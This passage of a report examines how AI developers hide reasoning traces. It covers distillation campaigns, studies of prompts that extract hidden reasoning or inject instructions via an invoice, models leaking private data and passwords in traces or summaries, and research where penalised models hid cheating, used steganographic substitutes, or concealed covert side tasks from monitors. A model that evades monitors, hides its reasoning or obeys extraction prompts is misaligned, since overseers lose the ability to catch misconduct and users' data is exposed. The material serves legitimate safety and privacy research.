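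The competitive reason for hiding reasoning traces is stronger. If a rival can use the traces to build a better model, a rule about OpenAI's own training would not stop it.

### What customers receive now

Developers have since settled on different arrangements. The table compares OpenAI's current guide for software developers with Google's *Gemini thinking*, Anthropic's *Thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run them.

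| Developer | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | On request; the newest models may require the customer to verify its identity | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | No | On request | Yes |
| Anthropic | No setting returns it | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Yes |
| DeepSeek (V4) | Yes, as a field beside the answer | No | No |

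Anthropic used to show customers more of Claude's reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Newer Claude models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary.

A model keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software often has to send the whole conversation back each time. An agent halfway through paying invoice 4471 still needs the reasoning it wrote before it opened the supplier file. The developer therefore sends the customer's software an encrypted trace, which the software stores and returns with the next request. The developer's servers then decrypt it for the model.

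In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. He also reports that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so a large customer may be able to negotiate access that a small one can't. The furniture maker could store its agent's complete encrypted reasoning about Northfield Timber's bank account in its own database for years without being able to read it. A thief who copied the database couldn't read it either, unless the developer's key also leaked.

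Encryption also protects the trace's integrity. Anthropic uses the signature to check that Claude wrote the reasoning sent back by a customer. DeepSeek's customers return the reasoning after a tool call as unsigned plain text, so a faulty or malicious component could change a line on the way.

Some of the rules around these traces exist to prevent copying of the models. OpenAI discards the encrypted reasoning if a customer moves the conversation to a less capable model or another organisation, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic may refuse requests for several recent Claude models to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. An employee who asks the invoice agent to set out exactly how it chose the account could therefore be refused, just as a rival company trying to copy the model could be.

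Most customers see only the summary. At Anthropic, a second model writes it, and the first model never receives it. A summary of the reasoning about invoice 4471 might read, "Checked the invoice against the purchase order, reviewed the bank details and made the payment." This is accurate but omits the discrepancy between the two accounts. A summary can also reveal too much, for example by repeating a password that appeared in the trace.

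Still, a summary could in principle give an overseer the one sentence they need about a mismatched account without revealing the full method that a rival wants. But the summarising model, which the developer chooses and the customer can't inspect, might leave that sentence out.

### How a model learns from another model's trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Someone collects questions, sends them to the teacher and saves its output. Training then adjusts the student to predict each token of the saved text from the tokens before it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

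Anthropic's documentation includes a question that shows why the trace matters: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both? The answer is 21. A student that trains on the answer learns to write "21" after that particular question, which is of little use with any other pair of numbers. The working is more instructive:

```
1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
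 147 = 7 × 21  + 0
```

In a trace that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, and the last remainder above zero is the answer. Each step is easy enough for a small model to imitate, and after many such examples it can apply the procedure to numbers it has never seen. The trace also provides far more tokens to learn from than the answer alone. On harder problems, it may show how the teacher model detected a mistake or gave up on an approach, which a polished answer usually omits.

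Those three lines are Anthropic's example of a summary. When a problem is short, a good summary may contain the whole method. On longer work, summaries and full traces differ more. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October 2026 article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's own measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The article does not give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much the student learned from the summaries.

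### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

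MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. All three companies concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's particular strengths.

DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, but it is the most relevant to hidden traces. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This produces training text without access to the trace. Claude's reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it if the explanation is sound. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces.

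Anthropic identified the companies partly through request metadata, such as the time and location of each request. It used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had asked for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

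Anthropic's investigators worked from records that every customer produces. Anthropic did not publish the researchers' names, and the people behind fraudulent accounts may not deserve much sympathy, but the same search could connect a journalist's account with a name. Detecting a coordinated campaign also means comparing traffic across accounts, including those of people who have done nothing wrong, such as the resellers' other customers. Anthropic shares technical indicators from this work with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

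Outsiders can do little to check the accusation. Anthropic described its evidence but released no logs or account records, which would have exposed users further and shown future copiers what to avoid. It is also hard to tell from the number of exchanges how much any Chinese model improved. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and used this to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported.

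Others questioned whether the conduct was unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long debate over where standard practice becomes fraud. Analysts told CNBC that the line between legitimate and illicit distillation can be blurry, according to MEXC's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms*. Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* reported that Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival model Grok, accused Anthropic of having itself stolen from human programmers. This charge of hypocrisy leaves open whether the copying took place.

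Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Chinese government replied directly only after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July and faced American accusations that the model was distilled. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

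The American government has since taken Anthropic's side. In September, a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on Chinese distillation (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and three others, and listed extracting reasoning among their tactics. This adds weight to Anthropic's account, particularly if the agencies relied on their own intelligence, though they are hardly neutral in a technological contest with China.

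Anthropic made larger claims the same month, which ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises. Anthropic alleged that one operation, which it attributed to Alibaba, used 151 million exchanges to target Claude's reasoning. Some of the accused laboratories had reportedly fed their own users' conversations into Claude, silently passed customers' requests on to it, or bought transcripts from resellers. If so, the copying exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude and did not know that an American company was receiving their words.

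### How well hidden traces stay hidden

In June 2026, Lu, Tsai and colleagues tested whether a user can get a model to reveal reasoning that its operator means to hide (*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*). They acted as both operator and attacker. As the operator, they instructed the model to protect its reasoning and treated the reasoning trace as invisible to users. As the attacker, they could only send prompts and read the replies. Because they ran open-weight models themselves, they could afterwards compare the replies with the hidden trace.

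A model may respond to pressure by making up a plausible explanation, so Lu and colleagues compared three texts for each question: the model's hidden trace under normal conditions, its hidden trace during the attack, and the reasoning that the attacker saw. If the visible reasoning matches the hidden trace from the attack, the model has revealed what it wrote there. A match with that trace but not the normal one also suggests that the attack changed how the model reasoned. If the visible reasoning matches neither trace, the model probably made it up.

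The table reports overlap as a ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. For comparison, the first row shows the result of simply asking the model to repeat its reasoning. The other rows show results from the paper's prompting method.

| Model | Visible text and hidden trace, same run | Visible text and normal trace | The two hidden traces |
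|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, simple request | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The text that Qwen3-14B showed the attacker overlapped with its normal hidden trace by 0.32, almost as much as the hidden trace from the model's own second attempt at the question did (0.34). Qwen3.6-27B revealed its reasoning from the attack run as closely as Qwen3-14B did, but that reasoning had diverged from its normal reasoning. Comparing only the visible text with the normal trace would have hidden this difference. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, mostly resisted, and what it showed had little in common with either trace.

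Shared words are an imperfect sign of shared reasoning, and Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to separate faithful exposure from imitation of style. They also measured how much a student model learns, which is what a rival would care about. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different kinds of output, using up to 10,000 questions, and gave it four mathematics tests and one programming test. These are its scores, in per cent, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher; the averages weight the five tests equally.

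| The student trained on | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| Answers only | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Summaries of traces | 69.3 | 26.0 |
| All usable exposed traces | 72.4 | 29.9 |
| Exposed traces with correct answers | 75.8 | 31.5 |
| The teacher's true traces | 70.3 | 32.2 |

Lu and colleagues report that, averaged across the tests, training the student on exposed traces worked 2.09 times as well as training it on answers alone, 1.25 times as well as training it on summaries, and 96.7% as well as training it on the true traces. The first ratio exaggerates the benefit because training on bare answers seriously harmed the student, probably by teaching it to answer mathematics problems without working them out. Training on the exposed traces raised the student's average by about a fifth from its level before any training.

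Training on the summaries left the student's average score unchanged, so on these tests replacing the trace with a summary protected the teacher well. The danger came from the prompts that got around the summary. A competing technique, which trains a separate model to reconstruct traces from answers and summaries, did less well overall but better on one of the mathematics tests. Even a developer that hides its traces perfectly therefore reveals some material for copying.

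All of these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reported the version of each student that did best on those same tests. Two of the tests are also so short that a few lucky answers could shift the result. On the other hand, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 15 times the 10,000 questions, so 150,000 was not too few to be useful.

Lu and colleagues did not test commercial systems, which may have stronger defences, because the providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction. In the study, instructions and filters made little difference. Training Qwen3-14B against the attack cut the overlap with the hidden trace from 0.48 to 0.15, and also cut the share of correct answers under attack from 34% to 13%.

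Evidence about commercial models comes from the companies. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models; they did not break the encryption or enter a database. Encrypting the stored trace did not prevent this, because the model itself works with the decrypted text.

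In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. Anthropic also reported that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, that some customers had to rewrite their software, and that since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by its more accurate safeguards. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of these safeguards below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 of every million innocent requests could be blocked and billed.

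### The developer's view and the customer's

When only the developer can read raw traces, its oversight improves. The developer can look for misuse and faulty behaviour across all its customers' agents, and it has less reason to train its models to produce presentable traces. It also decides when outside reviewers may see the traces. Independent researchers can study the traces of open-weight models, but their findings may not hold for leading commercial models.

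The furniture maker loses oversight of an agent whose mistakes it will have to pay for. If it monitors only the agent's actions, it has the same disadvantage as OpenAI's March 2025 monitor without the reasoning trace, which missed far more cheats than the monitor with the trace. A summary of the trace may help the furniture maker catch some of what it would otherwise miss.

The developer's monitor can't fully take the customer's place. It may be checking for hacking, distillation or disobedience, and a payment to a supplier is none of these. The trace shows that the two account numbers differ, but only the furniture maker knows whether it ever accepts a change of bank by email.

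With DeepSeek's readable traces, the company could run its own monitor on every payment and hold back the one to Northfield Timber. If it ran the open weights on its own computers, no model developer would receive its invoices. It would then have to secure the traces itself, with no developer watching for problems it had missed. DeepSeek's rivals would also benefit from readable traces. An earlier version of DeepSeek's documentation invited users to "view, display, and distill" the reasoning.

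A developer that wants to keep its traces hidden could still run a customer's check on them. The furniture maker might write the rule "flag any payment where the invoice and the supplier file give different accounts", and the developer would apply it to the raw trace and return only yes or no. A rival would learn almost nothing from one such answer, though the developer would have to limit how many questions each customer could ask. The furniture maker would have to trust the developer to run the check honestly, as it already does with summaries, but it could test the check by sending in a false invoice of its own.

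## Private data in reasoning traces: the "Leaky Thoughts" experiments

An agent's trace contains whatever the agent is working on. For the furniture maker's agent, that means prices and account numbers. A personal assistant that books restaurant tables and medical appointments can see its user's age, address and health conditions. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information reaches the trace when the agent is told to keep it out. The study appeared in June 2025, three months after OpenAI first reported how much reading traces helps a monitor.

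### Placeholders that the models ignored

Green and colleagues judged privacy by context. For example, a doctor may need to know the user's age, but a restaurant doesn't. For their main test, they invented 20 people, each with a profile of 26 facts, and eight situations, such as booking a table. Each prompt gave the model a whole profile, a situation and a question about whether to share one of the facts, for a total of 4,160 prompts (20 × 26 × 8). In a second test, the models carried out tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a discussion forum.

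The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, eight of them reasoning models. In the main test, they told the models to replace personal data in the trace with placeholders such as `<name>`. The table shows the results for five of the reasoning models.

| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with real personal data |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 0.75% | 19.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.37% | 49.46% |
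| R1-Llama-70B | 0.41% | 52.94% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.12% | 54.64% |
| s1.1-32B | 0.93% | 78.02% |

The other three fell between 51% and 54% for real data. The instruction covered the trace in every case, including some where the model was right to share the fact. A model can hardly tell a doctor someone's age without writing it down at some point, but anyone who reads the trace learns the age, whether or not the model was right to share it.

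Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces by hand to find out how the private data got into them. About three-quarters of the leaks were recall, as when a model that had to decide whether to share the user's age began by writing the age down.

When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points. The models' answers scored about 10 points higher on privacy, but two of the models also withheld more facts that they should have shared. OpenAI found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so the extra text that helps overseers also exposes more personal data to them.

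### How the data leaves the trace

Some models continue reasoning inside their answers. In one restaurant booking, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used the placeholder for the user's age and refused to share it, but then started reasoning again in the answer and mentioned that the user was 41. Reasoning spilled into 5.55% of answers on average, and into 26.4% for s1-32B. These figures are rough because the researchers counted answers that contained words that typically open a trace, such as "Okay".

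An outsider can also try to extract the trace by putting an instruction in the agent's input that tells the model to repeat its earlier reasoning, and the model may comply. For the invoice agent, such an instruction could arrive in an invoice. Green and colleagues compared this attack with one that asks the model to repeat its original instructions. In 24.7% of cases on average, the attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private fact that the other attack had not.

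"Leaky Thoughts" also tested a defence in which the model was stopped at the end of its trace, a second model replaced all the personal data it found with placeholders, and the first model then answered from the edited text. On average, usefulness fell by 8.13 percentage points and the privacy of the answers improved by only 3.13. These figures understate the defence's value because they leave out the benefit of a cleaner trace. Among individual models, R1-Llama-70B lost 15 points of usefulness, while DeepSeek-R1 gained five and became no more private, apparently because it took personal facts from the prompt and ignored the edited trace.

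### A password in the summary

The summaries that most customers see instead of raw traces can leak too. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (August 2025), Sam, Robey and colleagues gave models a secret and a password in 500 invented scenarios. The model had to tell the secret to users who supplied the password, refuse everyone else and never reveal the password itself.

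Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed neither the secret nor the password in its answers to ordinary requests from users without the password, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. In one scenario, a user asks for a campfire story and admits to having forgotten the password. The model politely refuses, but the summary above its answer includes the required password, "EnchantedEvening". A user who can see the summary can gain access by pasting that word into the next message.

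The answers also leaked when the researchers wrapped the request in a standard text that tells a model to disregard such rules. Under this attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the information in only 40.4% of cases. Sam and colleagues suggest hiding the trace in sensitive applications, or having an ordinary program check passwords so the model doesn't need to know them. The second idea would suit the furniture maker, whose payment tool could look up each supplier's account in the supplier file. The agent would then never handle the number, and a forged invoice could not redirect the money.

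### Sensitive conclusions from harmless records

A model can leak private information it was never given if it can infer that information from other data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows lunch with Jason M. on the same day. The contacts list identifies Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

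Nobody attacked the system, and each record is unremarkable by itself. Qiao and colleagues count a case as this kind of leak only if the conclusion is sensitive and no single tool result supports it, but two or more together do. A filter that looks for passwords and account numbers would remove nothing.

The study, first posted in December 2025, created 1,000 artificial cases. A 2026 revision tested four models with reasoning switched on and checked each model's reasoning trace and answer separately.

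| | Answer leaks | Answer does not leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace leaks | 2,855 | 440 | 3,295 |
| Trace does not leak | 402 | 303 | 705 |
| Total | 3,257 | 743 | 4,000 |

A company that checked only the answers would have passed 743 cases as clean, but the trace contained the sensitive conclusion in 440 of them (59%). Checking only the traces would have missed a similar share, since 402 of the 705 clean traces (57%) came with an answer that leaked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90.4% of its traces and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 67.7%. Gemini's rate may be lower partly because Google releases only summaries of its traces.

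These rates do not measure how often such leaks happen in ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues started from a sensitive conclusion, split it into fragments and placed them in records that the agent needed for its task. The agent therefore had to read every fragment, but in each case it could have given a good answer without stating the conclusion. It completed the task in nearly all the runs.

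### Training and steering models to keep data out

Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from writing private data in their reasoning traces. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, trained five open models on 350 example traces that name no one. They also tried a long privacy instruction without training. The instruction seemed to work well on the stronger models, but the scores need some caution because they came from an AI judge. For a small DeepSeek model, the instruction raised the judge's privacy score by 20 points even though the measured share of private words in the trace rose slightly.

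Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treated the problem as a general failure to follow instructions. If models ignore privacy instructions in the trace because they ignore all instructions there, teaching them to follow instructions of any kind should help. The training data for the trace consisted of about 1,000 school maths problems with traces that another model had rewritten to follow an instruction, such as to reason in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of this data concerned privacy. The researchers trained a separate set of adjustments for the answer, and the software switched between the two sets when the trace ended.

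In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce leaks without training the model. They recorded the model's internal activity on prompts that led to leaking traces and on prompts that didn't, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction associated with leaking. When the model reads a new prompt, the method shifts the model's activity away from that direction before it starts to write.

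The table gives results for single models. The measures differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Model | Effect on privacy | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on private traces (Das and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Judge's score up from 66.5 to 91.7 | Judge's score down from 98.1 to 97.8 |
| Training to follow instructions in the trace (Puerto and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | Score on the password test up from 41.2 to 93.1 | Maths accuracy down from 45.0% to 28.0% |
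| Steering (Batra and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | Leaking traces down from 72.7% to 59.5% | Score up from 0.812 to 0.843 |
| Steering (Batra and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Leaking traces down from 38.5% to 31.6% | Score down from 0.758 to 0.710 |
| Training on what to disclose (Qiao and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | Leaking answers down from 78.4% to 64.8% | Completed tasks down from 98.8% to 97.4% |

The largest gain in privacy came with the largest loss of ability. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set partly caused this loss. The smallest model they tried became less private on the password test. Steering takes little compute, but more than half of QwQ-32B's traces still leaked private data when it was used. Qiao and colleagues tested their training with reasoning switched off, so their result doesn't show whether the training reduces leaks in traces.

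*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach models when sharing information is appropriate, which reduced leakage while keeping the models useful. Puerto and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind still left private data in the reasoning traces.

### Whether privacy training also hides evidence

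Every method in the table except the last aims to change the trace, which is the text a monitor relies on. After privacy training, the invoice agent might write, "The account on the invoice differs from the one on file, but the email explains why." That would protect the supplier and alert the monitor. It might also write only, "Bank details reviewed." Both sentences are private and can precede a completed payment, so training that rewards only privacy and task success does not favor the first. *Monitorability Is Trainable* makes the same point about training for short traces, which need to keep only what the task requires.

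Das and colleagues propose, as a next step, using reinforcement learning to penalise private data in the trace. OpenAI used a similar kind of penalty in 2025 to discourage models from revealing cheating in their traces, but some of the cheating continued and was hidden. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that small models penalised for using certain words, including people's names, learned to use substitutes, even for names they had never been penalised for using.

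The closest measurement of the conflict comes from Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 15,000 maths problems with traces that another model had rewritten in the voices of various characters. The training data contained no examples of evading a monitor. They then gave the model a covert side task along with its main task, and a monitor checked the trace for signs of the side task. The monitor's G-mean² fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the trained one, although nobody had told the model to hide anything. When the model was told to hide the side task, it fell to 0.22.

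This training closely resembles that of Puerto and colleagues, who also used maths traces in characters' voices. Puerto and colleagues chose to train on examples because reinforcement learning might harm monitoring, but Yong and colleagues also trained on examples, and monitoring still suffered. The privacy method may do less harm, since Yong and colleagues say the earlier training achieved modest control.

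Two of their other results are more encouraging. Side tasks that the model could not do without written reasoning remained easier to detect, and asking the model to be open about its reasoning recovered much of the loss. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) also found that monitorability tends to be higher when models have some kinds of control over the trace, such as following instructions to add text or change its style. This finding may not apply to privacy training, which mainly teaches a model to leave things out.

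None of these studies trains a model for privacy and then tests whether a monitor can still catch its misconduct. Puerto and colleagues discuss the risk, but their main experiments measure privacy, obedience and usefulness. A direct test could use two copies of the invoice agent, one trained to keep bank details out of its trace. Researchers would give both copies the same mixture of genuine and forged invoices and compare how well a monitor detected the bad payments. Forged invoices would make the test demanding because the account number is both the private data and the evidence of fraud.

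### Filtering the stored copy

A company can avoid this risk by filtering the stored record instead of training the model. The monitor reads the raw trace while the agent works, and a filter removes personal data before the company stores the trace. This doesn't make the model's answers worse, because the filter acts on a copy, whereas Green and colleagues edited the trace that the model was about to use.

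Editing the reasoning trace can make a model less useful even when the filter is perfect. Puerto and colleagues tested Green and colleagues' method with a filter that was given the private words in advance. On the password test, Qwen3-14B gave the secret to 65% of the users who supplied the right password, compared with 73% without any protection and 83% after the privacy training.

Real filters are far from perfect. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds: fixed text patterns, a simple statistical classifier, a small model called GLiNER2 that labels names and numbers, and a large language model acting as a judge. The paper's main score runs from 0 to 1 and gives a credit card number nine times the weight of a name. With Claude Opus as the judge, the filter scored above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral models but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1.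 GLiNER2 missed more items overall but was better on the most sensitive ones. On DeepSeek-R1 text, the fixed patterns did best, but no filter scored above 0.64.

A filter that works today may therefore fail when the company changes its model. The test also counted only word-for-word repetition of personal data, so it would have missed a sentence that described an employee's job search in different words.

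Das and colleagues object that an external filter only moves the risk, because the filter and the connection to it handle everything the company wants to protect. Ahrend and colleagues add that a filter built on a language model is a second opaque system with its own failures. Both objections are fair, but a filter is easier to check than a change in a model's behavior. The furniture maker can send the filter a thousand traces containing known account numbers and count how many of the numbers get through, while it would be harder to count the suspicions that a retrained agent no longer writes down.

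Many customers can't filter their agents' traces because they hold only encrypted copies. But in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted pieces of reasoning without any developer's key. People had posted these pieces in public repositories. In the recovered text, the researchers found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, including 33 passwords from real user sessions.

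That is only about one item for every 570 pieces, but the leaks exposed real personal data, whereas the laboratory tests used invented profiles. Some of the data came from the model's memory and had never been in the user's input. Some people had removed private data from their logs before posting them, but they could not remove it from passages they were unable to read. Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the companies. Even so, a thief who copied the furniture maker's database might have learned more from its encrypted traces than the company expected.

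### Traces in shared memory

A trace can also reach other agents inside the same company. Suppose the furniture maker's agents share a memory, where the software saves their notes and later fetches those that seem relevant to a new task. The agent that handles email reads a message from Northfield Timber's owner asking for quick payment because of medical bills. The agent repeats this in its trace, which the software saves to the shared memory.

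A week later, another timber company asks how soon the furniture maker pays its suppliers. A different agent answers such questions and has no access to the inbox that received Northfield's message. The software searches the memory for notes about timber suppliers and payment, finds the old trace and adds it to this agent's prompt, including the part about the owner's medical bills. The agent could then reveal the bills by accident, or the other company could instruct it to repeat everything it has about Northfield.

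The search selects notes by relevance and doesn't check who was supposed to read them unless someone has added that step. A shared memory also combines fragments of information that would otherwise be spread across separate agents, so each agent has more material for the kind of inference that Qiao and colleagues studied.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that existing security guidance was not designed for agents that share memory. They rated 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. Data leakage averaged 1.34, the second-lowest of nine categories and well below the minimum of 2 they expected. The ratings concern the guidance, so they don't show how often traces leak through shared memory.

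Separating the agents completely would bring back the problem from the three-agent version of invoice 4471, where the agent that made the payment had seen only the word "verified". A short shared note, such as "amount checked, account not checked", would have given it the information it needed. The company could keep the full trace in a log that investigators can search but agents cannot.

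## Removing customer data from exported agent traces: a 2026 benchmark

A log that only the furniture maker's investigators can search won't help much when the fault is in someone else's software. If the invoice agent starts mixing up suppliers, the vendor that built it will ask for a record of a faulty run so it can find the mistake, but it doesn't need to know who the suppliers are. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of preparing such a record. For each one, they measured whether a program could still repair the fault and whether a reader could still work out which customer the run concerned.

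An execution trace is the telemetry recorded during one complete run of an agent. It can include the model's reasoning, which may itself leak private data, but it is mostly tool calls, results and measurements.

### How agent telemetry is built

Telemetry software records each operation as a span, which has a start time, a duration and a set of named values called attributes. Spans nest inside one another. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual tree for an agent, with one span for the whole run and, beneath it, a span for each request to the model and each tool call. For invoice 4471 the tree might look like this:

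```
invoke_agent    invoice-agent
  chat          (reads the invoice)
  execute_tool  get_purchase_order
  execute_tool  get_supplier
  chat          (decides which account to use)
  execute_tool  create_payment
```

The spans often pass through a collector, a program that sits between the application and the database where engineers view them. The collector's receivers take the spans in, its processors change them, and its exporters send them on. A company can therefore remove sensitive data in the collector before anything leaves its own systems, as Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, recommends in its documentation.

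OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions for generative AI divide the attributes roughly as follows.

| Recorded as standard, where available | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|
| Operation, provider and model | Messages to and from the model |
| Numbers of input and output tokens | The developer's instructions to the model |
| Why the model stopped writing | Definitions of the available tools |
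| Tool name, type and call number | Tool arguments and results |
| Type of error, if any | Search queries and the documents found |

One setting controls most of the right-hand column. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that its default is `NO_CONTENT` and that its other values put the content on the spans, in separate event records, or in both. The setting determines where the content goes but doesn't select which parts to record, so a developer who wants one field from a tool call may end up collecting whole conversations.

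If a company stores the content separately instead, the conventions recommend uploading it regardless of the capture setting, even for runs whose spans the company doesn't keep. The company may therefore have a complete archive of the content even when its telemetry appears to contain none.

As of 4 December 2026, Holloran found that everything in the conventions was still marked as in development, and names do change. The April version's attribute for tokens written to a temporary store, `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, is named `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens` in Holloran's December code. That change doesn't affect privacy, but if a collector deletes a sensitive attribute by name and the project renames the attribute, the rule stops working without any error. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) declared version 1 of its language for editing telemetry stable, but the attribute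 names used in such rules can still change.

OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* describes processors that can delete or hash a chosen attribute, discard whole spans, rewrite text that matches a pattern, or delete every attribute that isn't on a list of permitted ones. The permitted list handles renamed attributes best, because it deletes any attribute whose name isn't listed. The guidance also warns that OpenTelemetry can't determine which data is sensitive in a given company, and recommends collecting only data that serves a purpose. However, it is hard to know in advance which purposes a deletion will defeat.

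### Sixteen records of customer B

In Xu and colleagues' worked example, a workflow selects one customer's records from a table and writes them to a file. The request is for customer A, who has 64 records. A faulty filter selects customer B instead, and the output contains 16 of B's records.

An exporter, which the benchmark assumes to be trustworthy, prepares a version of the execution trace. A diagnostic program reads this version and a public list of permitted changes to the workflow's settings. If it finds enough evidence, it proposes up to two changes at one stage. A separate program applies them to a copy of the original workspace and reruns the whole workflow. The benchmark then compares the new output with the correct one. This test is stricter than checking whether the diagnostic program noticed a fault, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a change that fixes nothing.

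The table follows the example through five versions. The addresses and tokens are invented; the outcomes are from the study.

| Version | Evidence about ownership | Output after the attempted repair | What a search for identifiers finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Request for `ana@alder.example`; rows belong to `ben@birch.example` | 64 records of A | A, tied with two other customers |
| Pattern redaction | Request for `[EMAIL]`; rows belong to `[EMAIL]` | 16 records of B | A alone |
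| Field deletion | None | 16 records of B | A, tied with B |
| Comparison facts | No row's owner matches the request; all rows have one owner | 64 records of A | No match |
| Pseudonyms | Request for `c-71f`; rows belong to `c-e08` | 64 records of A | No match |

Pattern redaction replaces anything that looks like an email address, account key or phone number with a placeholder, which makes the request and the rows look the same. The diagnostic program treats the placeholders as unknown values and makes no change. A poorly designed program might treat matching placeholders as evidence that the right customer's records had arrived, which would be worse.

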